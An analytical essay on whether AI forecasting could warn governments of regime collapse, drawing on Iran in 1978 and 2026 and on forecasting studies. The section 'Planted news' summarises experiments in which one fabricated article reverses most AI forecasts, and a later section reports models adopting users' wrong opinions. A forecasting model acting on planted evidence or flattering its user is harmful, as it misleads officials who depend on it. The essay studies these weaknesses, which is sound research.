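In May, during an uneasy truce between the United States and Iran, The Economist asked for a forecast from Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), a RAND system then about three months old. ISF gave Iran's regime a 20% chance of collapse or replacement by the end of 2026, which The Economist said was higher than many experts would give. The system had no access to classified intelligence, and no one checked its inputs and output, although RAND usually does this for government clients. Anthony Vassalo, who runs RAND's forecasting technology, calls ISF "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted.

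RAND's human experts had discussed the same danger in January, after a collapse of Iran's currency set off nationwide protests. In RAND's *Protests in Iran* (2026), Michelle Grisé observed that the protests had spread faster than earlier ones and drawn in more of the public. She thought the regime was less able to absorb shocks because the United States and Israel had weakened it militarily. Unlike the 20% forecast, her analysis explains why the regime might be in danger. But anyone can score the forecast on 1 January, which isn't possible for her claim that the regime had become less resilient.

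The regime had already survived one severe test before the forecast, the succession of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader on 8 March 2026. No popular uprising immediately followed, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, which describes consolidation as the regime's only viable route to survival. The succession shows why "regime replacement" needs a careful definition. A new supreme leader from the same system presumably does not count, but a takeover by the Revolutionary Guards that kept a cleric as figurehead might.

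A 20% chance over the seven and a half months from mid-May is high, equivalent to about 30% a year at a constant rate. In the Task Force model's worldwide test, the riskiest tenth of countries had an onset rate of 11%, though that model counted somewhat different events. ISF's forecast therefore implies that Iran was in much greater danger than the typical country on a watch list, which was plausible so soon after mass protests and a war.

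The forecast also goes out of date. If the monthly risk was constant and the regime was still standing, the chance of its falling by the end of the year dropped from 20% in May to about 8% on 1 October and 3% on 1 December. An official who found the original figure in a briefing paper in late autumn and treated it as current would have greatly overestimated the remaining risk, even if ISF had been exactly right in May.

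The outcome will also provide little evidence about whether ISF's 20% forecast was right. Suppose an expert had given the regime a 5% chance of falling. Its fall would be four times as likely under ISF's forecast as under the expert's, which would be moderately good evidence for ISF. Its survival would favor the expert's forecast, but only by a ratio of 95 to 80, too little to help much in choosing between them.

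A set of forecasts would be far more informative. Suppose ISF gave each of 20 unrelated regimes a 20% chance of collapse, and the expert gave each 5%. The chance of all 20 surviving would be about 1% if ISF was right and 36% if the expert was. If all 20 survived, that would be strong evidence against ISF's forecasts, though it would not prove the expert right.

A prediction market is not much use as a second opinion on an AI forecast if the AI relied on market prices. In a Financial Times test described by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but its written reasoning showed that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If an AI forecast of a regime's survival matches the market price, a buyer should therefore check whether the system used that price.

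De Neufville thinks the main difficulty is using such forecasts, because a decision-maker also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. An official could ask an AI system how the 20% probability would change if oil workers went on strike or the army split. Human forecasters could answer too, but each new question takes them time. But Alexander notes that it is still unclear how well AI can make such conditional forecasts.

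### Countries with little news coverage

A system that learns from the news is likely to have less information about countries that get little coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) measured coverage in 22 countries by dividing the number of English-language news articles about conflict by the number of violent events and protests that ACLED recorded. Israel had 63.9 articles per event and Myanmar had 0.29, a 224-fold gap before rounding. Apart from Yemen, the countries with active conflicts that had the least coverage per event were all in sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia.

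Nemkova then asked two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether deaths from armed conflict in a given country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over a 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on data about recent deaths and violent events that did not identify the country.

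Nemkova tested all the forecasters on the same 660 cases, 132 of which were escalations, and scored them by F1. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of escalations that a forecaster correctly predicted. A perfect score is 1.

| Forecaster | Little coverage | Medium coverage | Heavy coverage | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
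| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 with recent event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with recent event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o never predicted it in the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. The models seem to have classified countries as violent or peaceful without distinguishing calm months from dangerous ones. They had little chance of doing better because they had no information about the month in question.

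The regression used data that the language models were not given, on how many people had died in recent weeks and whether the killing was speeding up. Nemkova is therefore wrong to write that the models had all the information the regression had, plus their knowledge of each country's history. In a second test, Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, which was still less than the regression had. More worryingly, these counts made the models' forecasts worse overall, when a useful forecaster should at least not do worse with relevant evidence.

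Both models date from 2024 and could not search for news, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's best systems forecast. The coverage gap still matters, because even a system that can search won't find reports that were never written. Preseen's use of Amharic documents suggests that sources in local languages could narrow the gap. Nemkova counted only English-language articles, so her figures may greatly understate how much people who read Burmese knew about Myanmar.

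### Questions that nobody asks

Tournament forecasters answer questions that someone else has written. This removes much of the difficulty of strategic surprise, because a government may never ask the question that matters, as happened with Iran in 1978.

Even specialists find it hard to ask about an upheaval before it happens. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public platform that has since closed, had a page of questions on threats from Iran. The page, *Iran*, covered the country's nuclear development, its foreign relations and the armed groups it supported. It had a label for the nuclear programme, with 11 questions, but none for the stability of the regime.

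The same platform asked whether the United States would strike Iran before 1 August 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) records that the question opened on 18 June, six days after Israel began bombing Iran, and resolved on 23 June. Even a forecaster who answered 100% immediately could have given at most five days' notice. Users could hardly have given earlier warning, because the question was posed only after Israel's attack had made an American one seem likely.

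Recent upheavals have left even less time. Assad fell 11 days after the rebels began their offensive in 2024. In September 2025 Nepal's prime minister resigned the day after police killed protesters in Kathmandu, and in October the army took power in Madagascar less than three weeks after protests began over water and electricity cuts. A forecasting platform could have given strategic warning of any of these events only if it had an open question months before the first protest or attack. Raising the probability from 5% to 60% once crowds were in the streets would improve the platform's score, but by then the news would have alerted the government.

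TIME magazine, quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), credits Metaculus users with predicting the date of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine two weeks ahead. The forecast was valuable, but Russia had spent months massing troops on the border, so the question to ask was obvious. Most revolutions have no such build-up beforehand.

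One remedy is to regularly ask the same question about every country. For example, asking each month whether each of 195 governments will fall within a year would require 2,340 forecasts a year. This would be slow and expensive with superforecasters, since Alexander says a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to work on a single problem. AI systems could do it routinely. Regular forecasting would also produce a full record of forecasts, including false alarms, which intelligence agencies have seldom kept.

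A standing list of questions in 1978 would have included whether the Shah would stay in power, but such a list would not have covered everything. For example, a forecast of whether the Soviet government would fall would not have covered whether the country would break up. Language models can also propose questions, and Good Judgment already uses AI to help write its own. But models can propose far more questions than any official could read, so somebody must still decide which ones deserve attention.

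Even with the right questions, a system could be much worse than people at forecasting the rare upheavals that matter most to a government and still score about as well overall in a tournament. Suppose one question in a set of 99 is about whether a government will fall, and it does, after the bots gave that a 2% chance and the professionals 10%. The bots would lose 161 points to the professionals on that question, but an average of only 1.6 points per question across the set. That is well within the spring comparison's margin of error of about 3.6 points either way.

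Tournaments may also reward habits that are unsuited to strategic warning. Metaculus's advice to favour the status quo is sound for most questions, but in 1983 the CIA's Senior Review Panel found that the same expectation of continuity had led analysts to overlook the possibility of a sharp break. A system that gives every regime a 1% chance of falling makes this error, yet for years it may score better than one that avoids it by giving a fragile regime a 15% chance. Tournament questions also usually resolve within a few months, whereas strategic warning concerns events six months to two years ahead.

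## Which causes of surprise could AI remove?

The fullest answers so far come from two studies. In an April 2025 report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, but they expected large gains if governments collected better data. Joel Brenner argued in the journal International Security in the winter of 2025–26 that AI will improve short-term political forecasts but will not end strategic surprise.

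Neither Balakrishnan and colleagues nor Brenner expects AI to predict the day a regime will fall. They disagree mainly about what prevents better warning. Balakrishnan and colleagues point to the scarcity of good data on rare events and the difficulty of modelling individuals' decisions. They think a big data-gathering project would improve warning more than further AI research would. Brenner thinks some data will always be missing or false, people will keep misreading the rest, and the future is not yet determined.

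One of Brenner's examples is Cuba in 1962. The United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had not placed offensive missiles there, since the Soviets had never done anything like it. Brenner argues that a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake. He is probably right, but better data did correct the error in this case, when a U-2 photographed the missiles soon after the flights resumed.

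### Reading what nobody has time to read

AI can help most with information that has already been collected or published. In 1978 many of the embassy's reports on Iran reached Washington as airgrams that senior officials seldom saw. An AI system could have read them all, translated the Persian press and transcribed any sermons that reached Washington. It could do the same for countries that an agency has no analyst covering. Balakrishnan and colleagues think AI could be especially valuable in such places just after a shock, when officials need to know quickly what might happen next.

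They also warn that AI can overlook local context, such as the fact that bread subsidies matter more to stability in Egypt while oil matters more in Nigeria. This was a good objection to statistical models that apply the same few inputs everywhere, but it is weaker against language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about both countries.

Combining information that agencies keep apart is harder. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest building separate models for public, secret and top secret data, and having an analyst with the right clearances compare the results. This would avoid putting every secret in one place. But all the models could miss a pattern that is visible only when two facts are combined. If one model's data had included the Shah's cancer and another's had included the embassy's reports on his moods, neither model could have connected the two.

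Some of the data the researchers want may not exist. They want detailed records of tens of thousands of conflicts and episodes of instability, but most collections hold dozens or hundreds. Goldstone and his colleagues found only 141 onsets of instability worldwide in almost half a century. A database could therefore reach that size only by including many riots and skirmishes, which forecasters can already predict fairly well. Balakrishnan and colleagues would eventually add synthetic cases generated by a computer, but Brenner objects that these imitate history.

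The shortage of records looks less serious now than it did in late 2024, when Balakrishnan and colleagues did their interviews. A language model learns about politics from ordinary text, so it doesn't need a coded record of every coup. The best systems now match professional forecasters in tournaments, though few of the questions are about upheaval.

AI might also recover some secrets without spying. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) discuss "social secrets", such as what ministers said in a closed meeting. They suggest that, in an extreme case, AI might infer roughly what was said from other evidence about the people involved. They treat this as an open question, and OpenAI sells the kind of system that would make such inferences. Such a system might one day estimate how loyal a general is, but it could not uncover a secret intention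 to change sides if the general had not yet considered it.

### Planted news

A system that reads everything will also read fabricated reports, which AI has made easier to produce. For *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) wrote one false news article for each of several hundred forecasting questions and placed it among genuine articles. When models were shown the false article, they reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it, depending on the model. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast only a third as often.

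They also let forecasting systems search for news as they normally would. Two of the systems were copies, built from published descriptions, of leading systems that companies already use. These were the results for questions about politics:

| System | Searches that found the false article | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system that searches once | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 98% | 63% |
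| xAI's Grok system | 97% | 74% |

The better systems did worse because they search more thoroughly. The archives they searched held only a few thousand short passages, so they would probably have more trouble finding a single false article on the open web. But anyone trying to mislead a government could publish more than one.

The models could not distinguish false articles from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie asked them whether passages were fabricated, the models flagged the fabrications but also nearly half of the genuine news. A system's accuracy record would not reveal the problem either. The false articles sometimes happened to point towards the real outcome, which improved those forecasts, so the average score hardly changed. The strongest defences that Zhang and Stadie tried stopped small attacks but not larger ones, and also discarded 39% of the genuine news.

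People judge a story partly by who published it, but Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that a forecasting system built on a small open model did not. One false article flipped 56% of the forecasts that disagreed with it, compared with about 12% that flipped by chance when the researchers reran the system. In a test with several false articles, the effect was the same whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. This is a serious weakness in a tool for reading foreign news, because analysts learn early to ask where a report came from, though larger models may be more sensitive to the publisher.

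Propagandists may be able to mislead language models without lying. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes tests on 14 mostly older models and concludes that true evidence can be enough. A government could do this by publicising loyal rallies but not strikes.

Brenner listed false information among the obstacles to AI warning, and these experiments strengthen his case. They also point to a problem with the plan for better data, since each new public source gives people another place to plant false information.

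### A second opinion

An AI system has no career to lose by studying an unwelcome possibility, unlike Douglas MacEachin's analysts at the CIA in 1988. An official can ask it every morning for the strongest argument that a friendly ruler is about to fall. It can also keep an unpopular hypothesis on file for years, when a human analyst might drop it out of boredom or embarrassment.

Researchers have only begun to measure how well models think of hypotheses before an event happens. *Before the Action* (2026) sets out a test of this ability. The techniques it covers include the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and the premortem, in which an analyst assumes that the favoured explanation is wrong and works backwards to find out why. The test is closer to the CIA's difficulty in 1978 than a forecasting tournament is, because nobody gives the model the right question.

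The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by people who build intelligence programmes around AI, proposes recording each judgement as analysts make it, along with the alternatives they considered. Each judgement would be scored once the outcome is known. Nobody could then change "all" to "most" between two drafts unnoticed, as happened with the estimate on Iran. The writers leave the judgements to people because a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. They admit that their approach has no long track record yet.

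AI can also update a forecast as often as news arrives. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) followed AI agents' forecasts from the early to the late stages of events. For agents that could do research, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 to 0.606, mostly when there was a lot of new evidence. Agents without research tools stayed near 0.769. These scores are too high to compare with the yes/no scores given earlier.

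Frequent updating doesn't guarantee early warning. In *FutureSim* (2026), a replay of past news, GPT-5.5's forecasts on a question about Nepal's prime minister followed a prediction market closely but with a slight lag, partly because the system had no social media posts to read. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that fresh news sometimes made forecasts worse, because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

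*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) gave small open models 1,613 pairs of questions and news items and compared the changes in their forecasts with those of human forecasters. The models often moved in the right direction, but by too little. This seems to conflict with the experiments on false articles, in which models moved too far. The difference may be because those articles addressed the question directly, while real news is usually less clear. A model that makes both errors would underreact to a gradual loss of authority like the Shah's and overreact to a dramatic rumour.

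### Does the model just agree with the person asking?

An AI model is of little use as a second opinion if it repeats what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven families of models in which users simply stated a wrong opinion, and the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. An official who asks why the protests are bound to fail may therefore get a convincing list of reasons even if that assumption is wrong.

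Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested newer models on factual questions. They suggested answers that contradicted the models' own and attributed them either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were right.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
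| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Sonnet 5 accepted almost all of the good evidence, but also most of the unsupported opinions. Opus 5 looks much more independent, but it also ignored most of the good evidence. An intelligence agency would want a model that accepts good evidence and rejects unsupported opinions. Shapira and colleagues found that telling models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

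In a related experiment, models followed the user's wrong belief about as often when only an independent grader would see the answer. This suggests that they were treating the user's opinion as evidence rather than trying to please the user. If so, analysts can easily reduce the problem, though only partly, by not revealing what they think when they ask a question. They can't do much about an opinion that runs through all the documents the model reads.

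### Many models, one mistake

Models also tend to reproduce the conventional view of a country. In Nemkova's tests without news, GPT-4o predicted an escalation of violence in Haiti in all 30 periods but never predicted one in Ethiopia, where 11 occurred. Similarly, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models given a market price stayed close to it.

Consulting several companies' models may do little to solve this, because the models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions, without letting them search for news. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means that their errors always rose and fell together. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

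How much it helps to consult more forecasters depends heavily on the correlation between them. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two is r, their average is as good as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and ten to only about 1.3. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6.

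Spiro's figure probably exaggerates how similar the models' reasoning is. If two forecasters independently give a coup a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same 90 percentage points. The range for human forecasters also comes from a different study.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares the forecasts themselves. The researchers work for Mantic, the start-up whose system did well in the Metaculus Cup. On 113 tournament questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that leaving either out of the best team of models lowered the team's score by less than 0.1 points. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, because its forecasts differed from the others' more often. The differences are small and the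 paper gives no margins of error, but the ranking makes sense.

Better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion between models improved accuracy when the models were different but not when they were identical.

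These results count against an assumption in each of the two main studies. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected generative AI to be less prone to human biases. AI may be free of some, such as fear for one's career, but models learn from human writing and can absorb its assumptions. Brenner expected rival AI systems to disagree so much that consensus would be unlikely, but warned that consensus would make surprise more likely. The measurements suggest that the systems disagree less than he expected, which makes his warning more important.

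### Better odds and faster warning

Even a well-informed and independent system would still have to forecast decisions that nobody has made yet. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare upheaval to a forest fire. AI might track how dry the wood is and predict how a fire would spread, but not when somebody will strike the match.

Brenner prefers to compare politics with the weather, which forecasters predict well for the next few days but hardly at all for a distant date. He thinks politics is even harder to predict, because governments react to forecasts and to each other, while the weather doesn't change in response to a forecast. He still sees value in lengthening warning by hours or days.

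Detecting events sooner could help governments a lot once a crisis has begun. Assad's government fell 11 days after the rebels attacked. If an AI system had detected by the third day that the army was not fighting, foreign governments would have had eight days to prepare instead of one. But this would have been tactical warning, and it would not have given governments reason to plan for a Syria without Assad in the summer of 2024.

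For strategic warning, the useful product is a more accurate probability. The Canadian analysts put numbers on more than 1,500 political forecasts, and the numbers matched events quite well, so Brenner goes too far when he writes that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". His objection is stronger for revolutions, because nobody has scored enough forecasts of them to know whether revolutions given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time.

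### Iran in August 1978: a thought experiment

Suppose that on 31 August 1978 someone had given a present-day AI system every American document on Iran, classified or not, and asked it how likely the Shah was to lose power within a year. The probabilities in this thought experiment are invented.

No one can run this as a real test, because the training data of today's models includes accounts of the revolution. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research finding that telling a model to ignore an outcome doesn't reliably recreate ignorance of it. The same difficulty affects Balakrishnan and colleagues' proposal to check models against past surprises such as Pearl Harbor and the Arab Spring. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before September 1978, and most of the journalists who wrote that text would have thought the Shah was safe.

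| Fact | Could the system have had it? |
|---|---|
| The consul's report from Shiraz that hostility to the Shah ran deep | Yes, it was in the files |
| The Shah's swings of mood since May | Yes, but in scattered reports |
| American pressure on the Shah to avoid repression | Yes |
| Khomeini's recorded sermons | Only if somebody had bought more tapes |
| The size of the crowds | Only if somebody had counted them |
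| The Shah's cancer | Only through spying or a leak |
| Whether the Shah would order massive force that autumn | No, because he had not decided |
| How many deaths protesters would endure before staying at home | No, because they did not know themselves |

A careful system would start from a base rate. Instability begins in about 2% of countries in a given year, which means odds of 1 to 49. The Task Force model would not have raised those odds for Iran, because it assigns full autocracies the lowest risk of any regime type.

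The system would then multiply these odds by a number for each piece of evidence. The number is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the Shah were going to fall than if he were not. Suppose the system gave 8 for protests that had continued for eight months even though the security forces had fired on some of them, ½ for a large and loyal army, and 2 for the Shah's indecision and restraint. The odds would then be multiplied by 8, giving about a 14% chance that he would fall.

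The last number matters most, because it depends on the belief that misled the analysts. If the system's output had reflected the general view that the Shah would crush any serious threat, it would have rated his restraint as a neutral 1 instead of 2, and the forecast would have dropped to about 8%. An analyst could have caused the same drop by mentioning in the question that the Shah would use force if he had to. If the system had been given information about the Shah's cancer, and this had doubled the odds, the forecast would have risen from 14% to about 25%.

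A good report that August might have put the chance of the Shah's fall at about one in seven, while still forecasting that he would survive. It might also have noted that the expectation of a crackdown rested largely on his crackdown in 1963, and that American officials were urging him not to repeat it. CIA analysts had missed that contradiction. An AI system could have pointed it out, unless the agency had barred it, like its analysts, from commenting on American policy.

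The report would also have listed what Washington didn't know, starting with the size of the crowds, which somebody could have counted. Two months later, the oilfield strikes could have changed the forecast within hours, while official opinion changed only in early November. But no report written in August could have given the date of 11 February.

### When regimes have AI too

Rulers can use the same technology against their opponents. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried that authoritarian governments would use AI to conduct pervasive surveillance, suppress dissent and manipulate information on a large scale.

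Better surveillance makes protest more dangerous, which raises people's thresholds for joining. In the ten-person society where one insult from a policeman led to a revolution, the thresholds were 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. Suppose facial-recognition cameras raise everyone's threshold by ten points, except for the one person who will protest regardless. The next person now waits until 20% are protesting, so the protest stops at one person. Nobody's opinion of the government has improved. If the cameras fail, or the police stop acting on the footage, the old thresholds return and 90% protest.

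An AI system that judged stability by counting protests would rate this country as safe. Its training would make this error more likely, since most of the upheavals in its training data happened before any government had such tools. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly warn that AI systems tend to apply patterns from past conflicts in their training data to new situations that differ from them.

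Surveillance may also make some regimes actually safer, because a ruler who learns early what people resent can make concessions or arrest the organisers. From outside, these regimes would look much the same as those that surveillance only makes look safer. To tell them apart, an intelligence agency would need to know how the police use what they learn and whether they would still obey orders in a crisis.

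Deception also makes forecasting harder. A government can fill the internet with machine-written praise, and exiles can fill it with reports that the army is about to mutiny. In 1978, a rough count of the stalls selling Khomeini's tapes would have been some evidence of his following, because each stall needed paying customers. Online posts are much weaker evidence of support now that one person with a language model can write thousands of them. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a strike that stops oil production, has become relatively more valuable.

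## Would a better warning have changed what governments did?

Better forecasts, from people or from AI, reduce the harm of an upheaval only if officials act on them. The CIA warned in May 2021 that the Afghan government would fall by the end of the year, but the American withdrawal plan still depended on that government lasting for some time. Governments can also prepare for an upheaval they think unlikely. A secret White House group was planning for a Soviet collapse while most American agencies still expected Gorbachev to manage the turmoil.

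### Was Iran in 1978 a failure of policy?

Balzer argues that Washington's main failure over the Shah was a policy failure. He accepts that intelligence was poor until the late summer of 1978, but thinks officials had enough warning after that to reconsider their support for the Shah and never did.

Some of the warnings were blunt. That summer a member of Iran's parliament, Hedayat Eslaminia, advised two American diplomats to watch the Shah closely and, if something was wrong, to urge him to prepare the country for change. One of the diplomats replied that this was premature. On 7 September Gary Sick, the White House aide for Iran, wrote a memo to President Carter after consulting specialists inside and outside the government. He described their impressions of the Shah as "universally pessimistic" and thought Iran could be ripe for revolution. Four days later, State Department analysts wrote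 that the Shah might have to abdicate by 1985, though they put the chance below 50%.

Yet senior officials held no policymaking meeting on Iran between late August and late October. Balzer considers this period the Shah's last chance to share power with the moderate opposition, whose leaders publicly sided with Khomeini in the last week of October.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had the most influence on the policy, and he wanted the Shah to use force. He had a private channel to Iran's ambassador in Washington, who hoped to become prime minister and chose what to pass on with that in mind. When an expert on communism came back from Iran and told Brzezinski that an Islamic revival was causing the unrest, rather than Soviet subversion, Brzezinski ignored the advice.

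Robert Bowie, the CIA's head of analysis, later said that by September his analysts understood Iran better than the policymakers, who were "not necessarily interested in using" their work. But Bowie was defending his own office, which in August had judged that Iran was not even "prerevolutionary". Balzer admits that the intelligence was still confusing in September. CIA analysts kept offering reassurance, and the DIA expected the Shah to last another ten years. An official who wanted to keep supporting the Shah could have found a report to justify it, even though the gloomy reports are easy to pick out now.

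Jervis doubts that better intelligence would have produced an effective policy. In a passage that Balzer quotes, he observes that leaders tend to resist information that their policy is failing and are reluctant to develop fallback plans. The argument in Washington that November supports his doubts. The American ambassador, William Sullivan, had come to believe that the Shah was finished, and on 9 November he cabled a proposal for working with a government of moderates that had Khomeini's approval from a distance. Brzezinski still wanted a crackdown. A perfect forecast of the Shah's fall would not have shown either man what would come next. Mehdi Bazargan, the moderate Sullivan had placed his hopes in, became prime minister but lasted only nine months.

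Balzer and Jervis may both be right, because keeping American influence in Iran was a different task from limiting the damage of losing it. Keeping that influence may have been impossible by September. To limit the damage, Washington could have looked for other places from which to monitor Soviet missile tests, slowed its deliveries of advanced weapons and planned how to get its citizens out. It could have done all this without a forecast that the Shah would fall, as long as it accepted that he might.

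Balzer proposes that officials decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider a policy. In 1978, for example, they could have agreed to meet if crowds kept returning after soldiers fired on them.

### The war on Iran in 2026

In 2026 the agencies expected Iran's regime to survive an attack, while some leaders hoped it would fall. Most accounts of what the agencies concluded before the war come from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to show they had been right.

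On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Trump at the White House that Iran was ripe for regime change. The fullest account is a New York Times article based on anonymous interviews, which The Irish Times republished as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). The Israelis reportedly expected street protests to resume and thought that intense bombing could help the opposition overthrow the government. American analysts checked these claims overnight, and the next day the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called the regime-change scenarios "farcical". He added that regime change could happen, because wars are unpredictable, but that the United States should not treat it as an achievable goal.

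About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, finished a classified report on the same question. Three anonymous people described it to the Washington Post, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime* (2026). Analysts had concluded that even a large-scale assault would probably leave the clerical and military establishment in power, and that if the attack killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the establishment would follow its procedures for replacing him. Two anonymous sources gave the Associated Press much the same account (Price and Jalonick, *U.S. intel assessment*, 2026). The White House did not say whether Trump had heard about the report before he approved the war.

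The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Khamenei in the first strikes. On 8 March, leading clerics chose his son to succeed him. Three days later, Banco and Landay of Reuters quoted an anonymous source who said that a "multitude" of intelligence reports found the regime in no danger of collapse. Their sources also stressed that this could change, according to The Jerusalem Post. The intelligence agencies' view became public on 18 March, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the regime "appears to be intact but largely degraded" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). The Associated Press (2026) reported that she repeatedly avoided questions about whether Trump had been warned of the war's consequences.

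The agencies were right that the regime would survive. After six months of war, generals and clerics with long careers in the ruling system were firmly in charge, according to *The US and Israel tried to topple Iran’s government* (Keath and Rising, 2026). Even Hakam (2026), a writer for an opposition website, described the regime on 5 December as trapped rather than gone, in *Iran’s Regime Trapped in Its Own “Neither War Nor Peace” Strategy*.

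Others were less confident that it would last. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports that on the day the war began, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave the regime a 59% chance of surviving the operation and a 55% chance of collapsing by the end of 2027. By 8 June they had cut the chance of collapse by the end of 2027 to 13%, well below the 20% that RAND's system had given in May for a much shorter period.

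But the outcome doesn't show that the agencies forecast better than the traders. On the official American scale, "unlikely" means a 20–45% chance, and the traders put the chance that the regime would fall during the operation at 41%, which is within that range. The leaks contain no numerical forecast to score.

Trump's decision to attack did not depend on regime change, which he reportedly said would be "their problem", so going ahead did not mean he had ignored the forecast. He mainly wanted to kill Iran's leaders and destroy its military power, which the analysts thought achievable. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made the same distinction at the final meeting. He supported an attack on Iran's missiles but not one meant to cause an uprising. In public, though, Trump said at the start of the war that it would pave the way for Iranians to rise up, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war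 leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026).

The forecast should have made more difference to how the government prepared. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, warned that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. Trump reportedly dismissed the danger because he expected the regime to give in first. The planning group was so small that it left out Gabbard herself and the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with any disruption to oil supplies. Anyone who thought the regime might survive had good reason to involve them, since a surviving regime could close the strait, as Iran effectively did within weeks.

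### When a low probability is worth acting on

Officials often have to decide whether to prepare for an event that will probably never happen. Suppose that preparing costs C whether or not the event happens, and saves L if it does. If the event has probability p, preparing saves p × L on average, so a simple rule is that preparing is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

About 7% of the Task Force model's alarms were correct in its worldwide test. The costs and savings below are invented to show how the same alarm can justify one measure but not another.

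| Measure | Cost (C) | Saving if the government falls (L) | Act when p exceeds | Average saving at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the embassy's evacuation plan | $1 million | $100 million | 1% | $7 million |
| Break with an allied ruler | $10 billion | $20 billion | 50% | $1.4 billion |

At a 7% risk, the evacuation plan is well worth making, even though the government will probably never use it. Breaking with the ally would be a bad mistake, because it would do about seven times as much harm as it prevented on average.

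Even if plans cost little, a forecast can save money by showing officials which countries to plan for. The model's test covered about 125 countries a year, of which about two had an onset of instability. If each onset required an evacuation, planning for all 125 countries would cost $125 million a year and save about $210 million, for a net gain of $85 million. Planning only for the 25 or so countries on the model's list would cost $25 million and save about $180 million. The net gain would be $155 million, nearly twice as much, even though the list would miss an onset every few years and more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

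The rule also shows how officials could have used the State Department's note of September 1978, which put the chance that the Shah would have to go "below 50%." If the analysts meant 30%, the risk was high enough to justify almost any preparation short of abandoning him, though "below 50%" may sound reassuring.

Costs and savings are much harder to estimate in real life, especially when they include a ruler's goodwill or a country's reputation. An official who dislikes a measure can exaggerate its cost. The rule also assumes that preparing for an event does not change its likelihood. That is reasonable for an evacuation plan that stays secret, but a public break with an ally might cause the fall it was meant to guard against.

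### The cost of repeated alarms

False alarms can be worth the resources spent responding to them and still do harm if they lead officials to ignore later warnings. Long runs of false alarms are to be expected. If each alarm has a 7% chance of being right and the cases are unrelated, there is a 48% chance that ten in a row will be false.

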